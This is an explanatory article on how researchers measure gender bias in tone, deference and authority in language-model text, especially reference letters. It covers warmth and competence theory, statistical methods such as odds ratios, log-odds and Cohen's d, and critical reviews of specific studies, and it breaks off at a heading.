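# Gender bias in language model text: tone, deference and authority

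## What does gender bias in tone, deference and authority mean?

Gender bias in language model text is a systematic difference in how a model writes about or to women and men when requests differ only in gender. The difference may be in which praise the model chooses, how it addresses people, or whom it presents as the expert. Most research compares only women and men.

Suppose a manager types: "Write a reference letter for my colleague Anna. She has managed projects here for three years." Another manager sends the same request about Daniel, with "he" in place of "she". Here are two replies, both invented:

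- Anna (invented): "Anna is a warm and dependable colleague who gets on with everyone. Her kindness holds the team together."
- Daniel (invented): "Daniel is a decisive manager who delivers on time. He is ready to lead a larger team."

Both letters are favourable, but an employer filling a senior post would probably ring Daniel first. Researchers call two requests like these, identical except for the cue to gender, a matched pair. If the replies keep differing in the same direction, the cue must be the cause. A single pair can't show this, because a model's wording varies from run to run even with the same prompt.

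A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict which word is likely to come next. It writes by repeating that prediction, and each prediction depends on all the words so far, including names and pronouns such as "Anna" and "she". If the training text praised women and men in different terms, a name changes how likely the model is to use each adjective. Developers then add post-training, a second stage that teaches the model to follow instructions and avoid unwanted output, and this can weaken the name's effect. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a study by OpenAI of its own models, gives an example. The researchers asked an unfinished version of the model GPT-4o-mini "What is 44:4". The reply to a user called Melissa mentioned adults and infants, while the reply to Anthony mentioned chromosomes and genetic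 algorithms. The finished model divided 44 by 4 and gave both users the answer, 11. Eloundou and colleagues warn against concluding much from a couple of replies, but the example illustrates how a name can affect the answer to a question it has no bearing on.

### Warmth, competence and agency

Social psychologists would describe the difference between Anna's letter and Daniel's in terms of warmth and competence. Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues (2002) argued in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* that when people meet others, they want to know whether those others mean well (warmth) and whether they can act on their intentions (competence). A group can score high on one and low on the other, and each combination goes with its own emotion: pity for groups that seem warm but incapable, and envy for groups that seem capable but cold.

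Housewives are stereotyped as warm but not competent, and career women as competent but not warm. Fiske and colleagues note that when people rate women in general, they tend to think of the traditional homemaker, and they rate women very positively, but mainly for warm qualities.

A second pair of terms, "agentic" and "communal", has a separate history. In 1966 the psychologist David Bakan used "agency" for a person's urge to assert themselves and master things, and "communion" for taking part in something larger. Andrea Abele and Bogdan Wojciszke later used the pair in a model of how people judge themselves and others, with "getting ahead" and "getting along" as shorthand. In a text, agentic language presents a person as a leader or as assertive, capable or independent, while communal language presents them as kind, helpful, cooperative or caring.

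Warmth and competence overlap with communion and agency, but the two pairs don't match exactly. In *Navigating the Social World* (Abele, Ellemers and colleagues, 2021), proponents of five competing models, including Fiske, worked out where they agreed. They concluded that warmth and communion are much the same thing, a blend of friendliness and morality. Agency, however, has two parts, ability and assertiveness, and competence in Fiske's sense covers only ability. For example, "She never gets a forecast wrong" describes competence but no particular assertiveness, while "He pushed the plan through against the whole board" describes assertiveness without indicating whether the plan was any good. Studies that count agentic words often mix the two parts, so a gap in "agency" may not reflect a gap in perceived ability.

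Readers also find some of these qualities easier to spot than others. Ayesh, Mohammad and Ousidhoum (2026), in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text*, had people rate 1,633 pairs of a sentence and a person or group it was about, mostly from social media posts about politics. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.60 for trust and 0.50 for sociability, the two components of warmth, but only 0.30 for competence. Reference letters discuss ability more explicitly than these posts do, so raters may agree more about competence in letters. Even so, a claim that a text makes someone look less competent needs more checking than a claim that it makes them look nice.

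### Tone, deference and authority

Tone is the way a text is written, apart from its content. It can be affectionate or direct, formal or casual, gentle or stern. "Don't worry, lovely, you only missed a bracket" and "Line 4 lacks a closing bracket" report the same error in different tones.

Deference is how far a text accepts a person's judgement and wishes instead of correcting, instructing or steering them. "You know your team best, so keep the deadline you chose" is deferential. A text can have a gentle tone without being deferential. For example, "You might feel calmer if somebody else checked the figures" is soft but still steers the reader. In *Language and woman's place* (1973), the linguist Robin Lakoff described one aspect of politeness in similar terms. In Lakoff's account, someone who says "Close the door" assumes a right to be obeyed, while someone who says "Won't you close the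 door?" appears to leave the decision to the other person.

Authority is the standing a text gives a person as a leader, expert or decision-maker. "Dr Mensah reviewed the data and stopped the trial" gives her more authority than "Dr Mensah helped the team reach a decision". Tone can take away a person's authority even when the text keeps their job title. Lakoff considered "lady doctor" insulting where "woman doctor" was the normal phrase, and thought "a lady I know is a dean at Berkeley" made the matter sound less than serious.

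### Described, addressed or asking

A person can be the one a text describes, the one it addresses, or the one who asked for it. In the opening example, Anna is the person described, her prospective employer is the reader, and the manager is the asker. When someone wants advice for themselves, they are both the asker and the reader.

Eloundou and colleagues distinguish "first-person fairness", which is fairness to a chatbot's user, from "third-person" fairness to the people whom a system ranks or judges. One request can involve both. In their example, Lakisha uses a chatbot to write a reference letter for Emily, who wants a job at Harvard. A model might write a worse draft because of Lakisha's name, or a warmer but less impressive one because of Emily's. A test that varied only one of the names would miss bias caused by the other.

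An earlier paper, *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020), divides human text along similar lines, by the gender of the person a text is about, the person it speaks to, and the person it speaks as. The last is the author, who is not always the same as the person asking, since the manager in the example signs the letter without having written it. Dinan and colleagues trained programs to guess gender from text along each dimension. The program trained on authors was right 78% of the time about authors but 47% about people described, where naming the same gender every time would score 50%. The program trained on descriptions carried over better, scoring 70% on descriptions and 68% on authors. Part of this pattern may come from differences in the training text, which was largely Wikipedia for descriptions and Yelp reviews and dialogue for authors. Even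 so, the results are a good reason not to infer from how a model describes women how it will address them or treat their requests.

### Difference, stereotype and harm

A difference in output is a stereotype when it matches a common belief about the group, and a harm when it leaves somebody worse off. If a chatbot writes stories whose heroes share the user's gender, its output differs by gender, but many users would like that. In another example from Eloundou and colleagues, Mary and John ask the same question, and the chatbot follows a stereotype by steering Mary towards nursing and John towards medicine. Whether this harms Mary depends on what she does with the suggestion and on how many other people get the same one.

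*Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023) lists two kinds of harm, allocational and representational. An allocational harm deprives someone of a job, a loan or some other good. A representational harm lies in how text portrays a group, for example by demeaning it or confining it to a narrow role, even if no one can point to a lost opportunity. "Bias" can refer to either kind of harm, but Dinan and colleagues use it in a purely statistical sense, for any pattern that lets a program tell texts apart by gender. They caution that other researchers reserve the word for disparities they find objectionable.

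Eloundou and colleagues give arguments for and against a model adapting to a reader's gender. Names are an unreliable guide to who someone is, which is a reason to ignore them, but some users would get a more useful answer from a model that took them into account. The case for adapting is much stronger when a woman has said she is a woman and asks about heart attack symptoms than when a chatbot has only a first name and a request for help with a CV.

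These distinctions are easiest to miss in praise. Glick and Fiske, in *Hostile and benevolent sexism* (1997), described a form of sexism that feels positive to the person who holds it. Benevolent sexism idealises women in traditional roles and treats them as in need of protection. Hostile sexism treats women with contempt and seeks to dominate them, and Glick and Fiske argue that both forms justify the same arrangement between men and women. In a letter, benevolent sexism might read: "She is a delight, and we all looked out for her when the work got hard." A program that scored only how positive the text was would rate that sentence highly, though it implies that she could not cope alone. These attitudes also harm men. Bareket and Fiske, in a piece for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, say they narrow men's opportunities and career paths, and a letter that never credits a man with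 kindness could well hurt him if he wants to be a nurse.

### Evidence from human writing

People wrote reference letters that differed by gender long before language models did. Madera, Hebl and Martin (2009), in *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, used a computer program to count words in 624 letters for 194 applicants to junior posts in one American psychology department. Letters for women contained more communal adjectives, such as "kind" and "helpful", and letters for men contained more agentic ones, such as "ambitious" and "confident", even after allowing for publications, honours and teaching. A broader index of agentic wording showed no overall gap. The effects were small. Communal adjectives made up 0.69% of the words on average, about three in a 400-word letter, so one or two words could shift a letter's score noticeably.

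Six psychology professors then rated how hireable the applicants seemed from letters with names and gender removed. More communal wording went with lower ratings. Neither agentic wording nor the applicant's actual gender made a significant difference. This is the main reason to suspect that a friendlier letter can keep an applicant from getting a job, but the evidence is suggestive at best. The professors rated letters and made no hiring decisions, and Madera and colleagues could not rule out that the women and men really did differ in the ways the letters described.

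The political scientist William Clark disputed the statistics in a blog post. Madera and colleagues had also tested whether the letter writer's gender changed the effect of the applicant's, which meant adding a term that multiplies the two. With that term in the equation, the figure for the applicant's gender gives the effect for a writer whose gender is coded zero, not an average effect, and the codes were 1 for women and 2 for men. After reworking the numbers, Clark (2010) still found fewer agentic adjectives for women, but no evidence of more communal ones. If he is right, the study does not show that women's letters contained more of the words that lowered the ratings, which its argument requires. However, Clark did not have the data and had to guess at the margins of error. His objection also holds only if the published figures come from the last step of the analysis, because Madera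 and colleagues entered the applicant's gender one step before the multiplied term.

Other studies of letters written by people also had mixed results. Madera and colleagues report that Trix and Psenka, who studied letters for medical faculty, found that letters for men were longer and used words such as "outstanding" more often. Schmader and colleagues also found more superlatives in letters for male applicants in the sciences, but no difference in length or in positive language generally. Later papers sometimes overstate the evidence. For example, Wan and colleagues say the 2009 study showed that men matched to more medical residencies, but that study did not examine residency matches.

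Lakoff's essay is the founding text on a separate question, how women themselves speak. Lakoff argued that girls learn a style that avoids strong statements. Its features include hedges, which are words or phrases that weaken a claim, such as "perhaps" or "I think", and tag questions, such as "John is here, isn't he?", which commits the speaker to less than "John is here". In Lakoff's account, a woman who learns the style gets a reputation for indecision, and one who refuses it is ridiculed as unfeminine. Lakoff acknowledged that the examples came mainly from introspection and offered the essay to prompt further research.

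Research followed, along with a good deal of criticism. In *Women Are More Likely Than Men to Use Tentative Language, Aren't They?*, Leaper and Robnett (2011) summarise the main criticisms, which were that Lakoff had little data, exaggerated the gap between the sexes, and treated women's speech as a defective version of men's. Some critics also argued that hedging results from low status regardless of the speaker's sex, and proposed calling it "powerless language". This objection is weaker than it looks, since Lakoff also attributed women's hedging to their subordinate position.

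Leaper and Robnett pooled 29 studies with 3,502 participants and found that women used more tentative language than men, by 0.23 of a standard deviation. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would be more tentative than a randomly chosen man about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. A model that made hedging a regular trait of its female characters would greatly exaggerate the difference. The gap was larger in laboratories than in everyday settings, and Leaper and Robnett interpreted the overall pattern as sensitivity to other people more than a lack of assertiveness. According to UC Davis, in *Women Are Sort of More Tentative Than Men, Aren't They?*, the researcher Nicholas Palomares found no difference in tentativeness when women and men wrote e-mails on neutral topics, such as recommending a good restaurant.

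## How are gender differences in model text measured?

Researchers usually measure gender differences by writing matched pairs of prompts, collecting many outputs for each prompt, scoring the text numerically, and testing whether the scores for women and men differ by more than chance would produce. Scoring takes the most judgement because researchers can't measure warmth or agency directly.

### Writing the prompts and collecting the text

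The cue in a matched pair is often a first name, which can suggest more than gender. Kelly and Joseph may call to mind different ages or backgrounds, so a study with one name for each gender can't separate the effect of gender from the effect of those two names. Using dozens of names helps, because their other associations partly cancel out.

Researchers also choose how much else to tell the model about the person. Wan and colleagues requested 120 letters from little more than a name, an age, a gender and an occupation, and several thousand from biographies in which they swapped names and genders. With a bare prompt, the model has to invent the person's achievements, which leaves more room for stereotypes. Using a biography keeps the facts the same for both genders and is closer to how people use chatbots.

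Researchers run each prompt several times to average out the variation between runs. A setting called temperature controls the amount of variation. Some outputs will be refusals or nonsense, and discarding them is reasonable if they are equally common for women and men. If a model refuses more requests about one gender, that difference is itself a finding, and researchers will miss it if they analyse only the remaining texts.

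### Counting words from a list

The simplest way to score a text is to count how many of its words appear on a list, such as a list of agentic words. Suppose a model writes 10,000 words of letters about men and 10,000 about women, and that 60 words in the letters about men are on the list, compared with 40 in the letters about women.

The odds of an agentic word are the number of agentic words divided by the number of all other words. For men that is 60/9,940, or about 0.00604, and for women it is 40/9,960, or about 0.00402. The odds ratio is one divided by the other:

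(60/9,940) / (40/9,960) ≈ 1.50

An odds ratio of 1 would mean no difference. With the women's odds in the numerator, the same data would give 0.67, so readers need to check the direction before they compare two papers. An odds ratio also doesn't show how common the words are. Here the gap is 20 words in 10,000, or one extra agentic word in a 500-word letter.

The result is also less certain than it looks. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of about 1.01 to 2.24. This interval is too narrow because the formula treats every word as independent, but if "leader" appears once in a letter, it will probably appear again.

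Word lists need few resources, anyone can inspect them, and they give the same result every time. However, they ignore context, so "She is not a confident speaker" scores a point for "confident". They also miss meaning that no single word carries. Ayesh and colleagues' raters gave a post likening Donald Trump to Hitler the lowest possible score for trust but a fairly high one for competence, although the post contains no word for ability. Ayesh and colleagues consider word lists useful for trends across large collections of text but much less accurate for single sentences.

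### Finding the words that mark each group's texts

A word list covers only the words its author thought to include. Researchers can instead compare all the words in the two sets of texts to find which are more typical of the men's letters and which of the women's. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, used speeches about abortion by Democrats and Republicans in the US Senate to show why this is harder than it seems.

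Subtracting one party's rate of use from the other's ranked very common words such as "the" and "to" highest. Odds ratios favored rare words instead. Republicans' odds of using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of Democrats, which makes sense, but their odds of using "April" were 7.4 times as high. A word that only one party used had an infinite odds ratio.

Rare words cause this trouble because chance affects them most. If a word occurs three times and each use is equally likely to fall in either set of texts, all three will fall in the same set a quarter of the time. Dropping words below some minimum count doesn't solve the problem, since words just above the minimum then dominate the top of the ranking. Dropping common words is also risky, because standard lists of words to ignore include "her", which Monroe and colleagues thought almost certainly had political content in a debate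 about abortion.

Their solution has two parts. They add a Dirichlet prior, which works like mixing some imaginary text into both sets before counting, and they then divide each word's score by its uncertainty. Let m and f be the number of times a word occurs in the texts about men and women, and M and F the total number of words in each. Let α be the number of imaginary uses of that word, and α₀ the total number of imaginary words. The log-odds score is:

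δ = log[(m + α) / (M + α₀ − m − α)] − log[(f + α) / (F + α₀ − f − α)]

Taking logarithms makes the score symmetrical, so that equally strong leanings towards men and towards women give the same number with opposite signs. The variance of the score, which measures its uncertainty, is approximately:

variance ≈ 1/(m + α) + 1/(f + α)

The z-score is the log-odds score divided by the square root of that variance:

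z = δ / √variance

In an invented example, both sets again contain 10,000 words, and the prior adds 1,000 imaginary words to each, in proportion to ordinary usage. "Leader" occurs 60 times for men and 40 times for women, and its α is 5. "Maverick" occurs three times for men and never for women, and its α is 0.1.

| Word | Log-odds score | Variance | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.37 | 0.04 | 1.91 |
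| Maverick | 3.43 | 10.32 | 1.07 |

The z-score ranks "leader" above "maverick" because 100 uses are much better evidence than three. Log-odds alone would put "maverick" far ahead. Neither word's z-score reaches 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The z-scores for the Senate speeches showed the expected contrast, with Republicans talking about the baby and the medical procedure, and Democrats about women and their right to choose. However, a few words such as "the" still ranked too high when every word had the same small α. Monroe and colleagues therefore recommend a prior based on ordinary usage, which gives common words more imaginary uses and so moves their estimated differences closer to zero.

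The ranking still needs interpretation because some words reflect only the gender given in the prompt. In letters about women and men, "she" and "he" will top the ranking, and pairs such as "actress" and "actor" may too.

### Classifiers and model judges

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new text. Wan and colleagues had ChatGPT write agentic and communal examples, trained a smaller language model on them, and used it to calculate the percentage of agentic sentences in each letter. A classifier processes the whole sentence, so it can handle phrases such as "not a confident speaker". Its results also depend on the views of whoever labelled the examples. Here ChatGPT in effect defined agency, and it had also written many of the letters. A classifier with two labels must also class a sentence such as "She led the team with great kindness" as either agentic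 or communal.

A model judge needs no training examples. Researchers give it a text and an instruction, such as "Rate from 1 to 7 how competent this letter makes the person sound". It can score qualities that are hard to capture in a word list, such as condescension. But the scores can change with the wording of the instruction, and the study is hard to repeat if a company updates or withdraws the judge.

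Language models can judge some simple questions well. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to decide whether other models' advice on moral dilemmas supported a particular action. Its verdict matched the human verdict on 88 of 100 answers, and most of the mismatches involved ambiguous advice. They chose a judge that was not among the models they were testing because models tend to favour their own writing.

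Warmth and competence are harder to measure. Ayesh and colleagues tested automatic scorers against their human ratings of trust, sociability and competence, which ran from −3 to +3. Each cell below gives the share of texts on which the scorer matched the human rating exactly, then the share on which it came within one point. The GPT models received instructions but no examples. Ayesh and colleagues trained BERTweet, a much smaller model, on part of the human ratings.

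| Scorer | Trust | Sociability | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common rating | 22% / 58% | 26% / 67% | 24% / 60% |
| BERTweet | 35% / 83% | 46% / 88% | 36% / 86% |
| GPT-4o | 43% / 91% | 44% / 92% | 34% / 80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% / 87% | 31% / 83% | 28% / 73% |

A constant guess comes within one point about 60% of the time, which makes rates of 80% or 90% less impressive. With only three grades (low, neutral and high), GPT-4o was right about trust 86% of the time but about competence only 63% of the time, while BERTweet was right about competence 74% of the time. Adding examples to the instructions often made the large models less accurate, because they chose "neutral" more often or took sarcasm literally. GPT-5.2 judged competence less accurately than the older GPT-4o, so newer models are not always better judges, though both are older than the strongest models of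 December 2026. Letters contain less sarcasm than political posts, so they may be easier to judge.

Human ratings of competence rose with how positive the post was overall (a rank correlation of 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match). This result is more worrying for research on gender, because a judge that measured only how positive a text was could appear fairly good at scoring competence.

Judges may also share the bias they are supposed to measure. Errors unrelated to gender mostly add noise, which makes a real gap harder to detect. But a judge that rates "Anna led the project" as less commanding than "Daniel led the project" will report a gap between otherwise identical letters. High average agreement with people doesn't rule this out, particularly as the people may have the same bias. A better check is to score each text twice, once with the names and pronouns swapped, and see whether the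 scores change. Researchers can also remove names and pronouns before scoring, as Madera and colleagues did for their professors, although a phrase such as "captain of the women's team" will still reveal the person's gender.

### Testing the difference

Once every text has a score, researchers use a statistical test to calculate how often a gender gap at least as large as the one they found would appear if gender made no difference. That probability is the p-value, and by convention a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. The p-value does not measure how large the gap is.

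Cohen's d does. It is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores within a group:

d = (average for men − average for women) / standard deviation

If letters for men average 42% agentic sentences, letters for women average 38%, and the standard deviation is 16 percentage points, d is 4/16, or 0.25. The psychologist Jacob Cohen suggested treating 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large, as a rough guide when nothing better is available.

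The distinction between effect size and statistical significance matters because a model can write thousands of letters overnight. With two groups of n texts each, the test statistic is roughly d × √(n/2), so it grows with the sample even when the gap stays the same. A gap of d = 0.05 is so small that a random letter for a man would score higher than a random letter for a woman only 51% of the time. With 100 letters for each gender, the statistic for this gap is 0.35, which is far from significant. With 5,000 for each, it is 2.5, which is significant at the 5% level.

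A published p-value can be tiny even when the gap is real but small, if the sample is large. Wan and colleagues' test of agency in ChatGPT's letters gave a p-value of about 10⁻²⁵ from 6,028 letters. If those were split evenly between women and men, the test statistic of 10.47 corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.27. A random letter for a man would then be more agentic than a random letter for a woman about 58% of the time.

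Cohen's d can be misleading for language models because the spread of the scores depends on the temperature and how varied the prompts are. If a model writes nearly identical letters, their scores have a small standard deviation, so a gap of one word could produce a large d. It is safest to report the gap in plain units as well, such as words per letter or points on the scale.

Another common error is to treat repeated outputs for the same name as independent. A thousand letters about Kelly provide little evidence about women in general. Suppose a study uses five women's names and five men's names and collects 100 letters for each. If letters that share a name are even slightly alike, with a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction is to divide the number of letters by 1 + (100 − 1) × 0.1, or 10.9. The 1,000 letters then provide about as much information as 92 independent ones. Averaging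 the scores for each name before testing the difference avoids overstating the sample size. Adding more names would help far more than collecting more letters per name.

Testing many words at once also produces false findings. If a study tests 2,000 adjectives at the 0.05 level and gender affects none of them, about 100 will still look significant. A stricter threshold helps, and the simplest way to set one is to divide 0.05 by the number of tests, which here gives 0.000025. Lists of the "top ten" words for each gender need particular care because any two sets of text will produce such a list, even two random halves of the same set. Shuffling the gender labels and repeating the analysis shows how large the differences in such a list can be by chance.

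A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that a model has no bias. A study with 20 letters could easily miss a large gap. The confidence interval is more informative. If the interval for the standardized difference d runs from −0.05 to 0.05, the study has good evidence that any difference is tiny, but an interval from −0.4 to 0.5 is too wide to tell whether there is a meaningful difference.

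### Asking models for their views

Jung and colleagues tested whether gender bias can be measured by asking models directly about women, which would be much easier than using letters. They gave 17 models the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, Glick and Fiske's questionnaire for hostile and benevolent sexism. The models rated 22 statements, such as "Women are too easily offended" (hostile) and "Women should be cherished and protected by men" (benevolent), from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each model saw one statement at a time and completed the questionnaire five times.

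The models' answers changed with details of the prompt that shouldn't matter. Ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon left 80% to 100% of a model's answers unchanged. Rewording the statements left 41% to 74% unchanged, though some change is understandable because new wording can shift the meaning slightly. The effect of reversing the order of the answer options varied most between models. With the order reversed, 91% of Qwen 2.5 14B's answers stayed the same, compared with only 19% for the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B.

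Models that scored higher on the sexism questionnaire also tended to score higher on one about racism, as people do. Taken alone, this result could have suggested that the sexism questionnaire measured a real attitude.

Jung and colleagues then had the models write reference letters for Kelly, described as female, and Joseph, described as male. They combined three ages with eight occupations to make 24 prompts for each name, and again ran each prompt five times. They counted words from five lists. Three were stereotypically male (agentic words, ability words and "standout" words such as "outstanding"), and two were stereotypically female (communal words and "grindstone" words such as "hardworking"). For each list they calculated an odds ratio, set up so that a value above 1 always meant a difference in the stereotypical direction, and then averaged the five ratios. They left out one model,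 Centaur, because it didn't follow the instructions well enough.

The table gives the average for the other 16 models. The number before "B" is a model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Average odds ratio | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.75 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 1.74 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.69 | 0.06 |
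| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1.68 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.68 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.65 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.65 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.65 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.64 | 0.08 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.62 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.59 | 0.11 |
| Mistral-Large 123B | 1.58 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.56 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.50 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.42 | 0.07 |

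Every model scored above 1, and model size made no consistent difference. Questionnaire scores did not predict how stereotyped the letters were. If anything, models that disagreed more with the sexist statements wrote more stereotyped letters. Jung and colleagues describe the negative correlations for sexism and racism as moderate to strong in their results section, but as weak to strong in their introduction.

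There is some reason to doubt the letter scores, however. The list of communal words includes "her" and "him" but not "his", and "her" is the counterpart of both. A letter about a woman therefore gains communal points from its pronouns alone. If two 300-word letters each had six other communal words, and one used "her" 12 times while the other used "him" three times, the communal odds ratio would be about 2.06. The average across all five lists would then be 1.21 even if the other four showed no difference. The program also counted any word that begins with an entry on a list, so "do" on the agentic list matches "document", and "est", presumably meant to catch superlatives such as "brightest", matches "established" instead.

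Averaging odds ratios inflates the scores further. A ratio of 2 on one list and 0.5 on another are equal and opposite differences, but their average is 1.25 rather than 1, the value for no difference. Averaging the logarithms would have avoided this. The scores in the table are therefore likely to overstate the bias, and they can't show which kind of word caused it.

These problems also weaken the comparison with the questionnaire. Most of the models fall between 1.5 and 1.7, and differences that small could partly reflect how often each model uses pronouns. The comparison also covers only sixteen models, many of them closely related. Even if they were unrelated, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.5 or −0.5 to be significant. The letters are therefore poor evidence that models with lower sexism scores behave in more sexist ways. They also provide no evidence that the questionnaire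 works as a shortcut.

The racism test is more convincing because it used no word lists. Jung and colleagues asked the models to recommend neighbourhoods to white and Black users who were moving to a new city, and compared how well off the neighbourhoods were. Larger models in the same family tended to look less racist on the questionnaire but to favour white users more in their recommendations.

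Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women trigger the safeguards that developers add in post-training, while a routine request for a letter does not. Fixed answer options may also distort the results, as people seldom talk to chatbots that way. Similarly, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* that models can pass direct tests of social bias and still show bias in a word association task.

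A questionnaire fairly tests what a model will say when users ask for its opinion of women. It is weak evidence about letters, stories or advice, so a developer who relied on a low sexism score could release a model that treats women and men quite differently in ordinary work. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) found that models' answers to survey questions resembled people's answers, but its researchers considered the task artificial. They then had models generate text and scored the words for warmth and competence.

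## Do models describe women as warm and men as capable?

Most of the models researchers have tested tend to describe women as warmer and men as more capable, though usually by a small margin. A few show no gap or the opposite one, and a single model's results can vary with what it is writing.

### Reference letters

Several later studies build on the letters that Wan and colleagues collected in 2023 from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, a Stanford model based on Meta's Llama. Both are far weaker than the leading models of December 2026, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

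In the first experiment, ChatGPT wrote 120 letters from one-line prompts, one for each combination of two names (Kelly and Joseph), five ages and 12 occupations such as student, chef and athlete. Wan and colleagues counted how often words from nine lists appeared. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the words were more common in Joseph's letters.

| Type of word | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Masculine | 1.25 |
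| Agentic | 1.18 |
| Ability | 1.08 |
| Leadership | 1.07 |
| Standout | 1.06 |
| Professional | 1.00 |
| Communal | 0.91 |
| Feminine | 0.85 |
| Personal | 0.84 |

Every word list except the professional one differs in the stereotypical direction, though some of the differences are very small. A ratio of 1.08 for ability means that Joseph's letters contain about 27 ability words for every 25 in the same amount of text from Kelly's. Wan and colleagues call these associations significant but give no confidence intervals. They also used only one name per gender, so the names themselves could explain differences this small.

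For the second experiment, Wan and colleagues took the gender-swapped biographies from Wikipedia. They kept 6,028 letters from ChatGPT and 4,228 from Alpaca, after discarding about 30% of Alpaca's outputs as empty, repetitive or off topic.

Wan and colleagues then looked for the nouns and adjectives most strongly associated with each gender. In ChatGPT's letters, "warm", "emotional", "beauty" and "delight" were associated with women, and "expert", "integrity" and "reputable" with men. Other words near the top of the lists don't fit the stereotype, such as "kind", "generous" and "humble" for men, and "trailblazer", "force" and "icon" for women. ChatGPT's lists also include "weekly", and Alpaca's include "orange", so some words probably made the lists by chance. A follow-up test linked the top words to gender stereotypes, but the researchers ran it only on words they had already matched to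 categories such as masculine, feminine and communal.

The scores for whole sentences are better evidence. Men's letters had a higher share of agentic sentences in both models. The gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation for ChatGPT, and about the same for Alpaca if its letters were also split evenly by gender. ChatGPT's letters for men were also slightly more positive (0.15 of a standard deviation). Wan and colleagues report that men's letters were more formal and more positive in both models, but two of those four results pass only a lenient 10% significance threshold.

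The classifier behind the agency scores was weak. When Wan later tested it on new sentences, it labeled 66% correctly, compared with 53% for giving every sentence the more common label. Because it made so many errors, the true gap could be larger or smaller than the measured one.

### Details the models invented

Some sentences in the letters had no basis in the biographies. Wan and colleagues found them with a program that judges whether one text follows from another. ChatGPT's invented sentences about women were less agentic than the full letters, and those about men were more formal and more positive. Wan and colleagues concluded that models amplify gender bias when they make things up.

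Their tests don't support this conclusion. For men, they tested only whether invented text scored higher than the full letters, and for women only whether it scored lower. In a one-sided test, a p-value close to 1 means that the difference was strongly in the opposite direction. The p-value for agency in men's invented text was 1.00 in both models, so men's invented text, like women's, was less agentic than the full letters. On all three measures and in both models, invented text differed from the full letters in the same direction for women and men.

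This is probably because invented sentences are often general praise, such as "a joy to work with", which mentions fewer achievements than a summary of someone's career. To show amplification, Wan and colleagues would have had to compare the size of the shift for women with that for men.

Other studies of letters agree with the main finding on agency. According to the systematic review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, Kaplan and colleagues found more agentic terms for men and more communal language for women in letters written by GPT-3.5. Jung and colleagues scored letters from 16 newer models and found stereotypical gaps in all of them, although the word lists they used probably inflated the gaps.

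### Biographies, reviews and letters

In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, Wan and Chang (2024) built a larger test with a better classifier. GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B responded to 5,400 prompts, of which 2,400 asked for biographies, 2,400 for reference letters and 600 for reviews of professors. Each prompt stated the person's gender and race. Wan and Chang used four racial groups, with five names for each combination of race and gender.

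To train the classifier, Wan and Chang took sentences from Wikipedia biographies and had GPT-3.5 rewrite each one twice, once to stress achievement (agentic) and once to stress social ties or service (communal). Two people checked the labels, and Wan and Chang removed ambiguous sentences, which left 3,724. Because each original sentence was rewritten for both labels, "she" should be about equally common under each, so the classifier had little opportunity to learn to associate women with the communal label.

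The classifier labeled 92% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 47% for a word list. Real letters are harder to classify because they also contain sentences that fit neither label, such as "I taught her for two years".

The table gives the percentage of agentic sentences in texts about men, then in texts about women. The bottom row is for the texts that Wan and Chang used to represent human writing.

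| Writer | Biographies | Professor reviews | Reference letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 42.5 / 38.3 | 36.1 / 32.8 | 57.9 / 53.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.9 / 52.5 | 43.6 / 39.5 | 53.1 / 47.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 56.3 / 52.0 | 41.4 / 35.7 | 60.2 / 55.5 |
| Comparison texts | 68.9 / 63.8 | 78.8 / 77.8 | 57.5 / 55.2 |

The percentage of agentic sentences was three to six points higher in the models' texts about men than in those about women, a difference of about one sentence in a 20-sentence letter. Wan and Chang report gaps twice as large because they compare the agentic percentage minus the communal percentage for each gender, and the two percentages add up to 100.

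Texts about men were more agentic than texts about women in all 36 combinations of model, text type and racial group. Texts about Black women had the lowest percentage of agentic sentences in five of the nine combinations of model and text type, and texts about Hispanic women had the lowest in the other four.

Race sometimes made more difference than gender. In GPT-3.5's biographies, 37% of sentences about Black men were agentic, compared with 40% for White women and 47% for Asian men. The gap between men and women was under two percentage points for Black people and over six for Hispanic people. A study that used only names typical of White Americans would miss these racial differences.

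### Are models more biased than people?

Wan and Chang conclude that models often show more gender bias than human writers. Their own figures give this little support.

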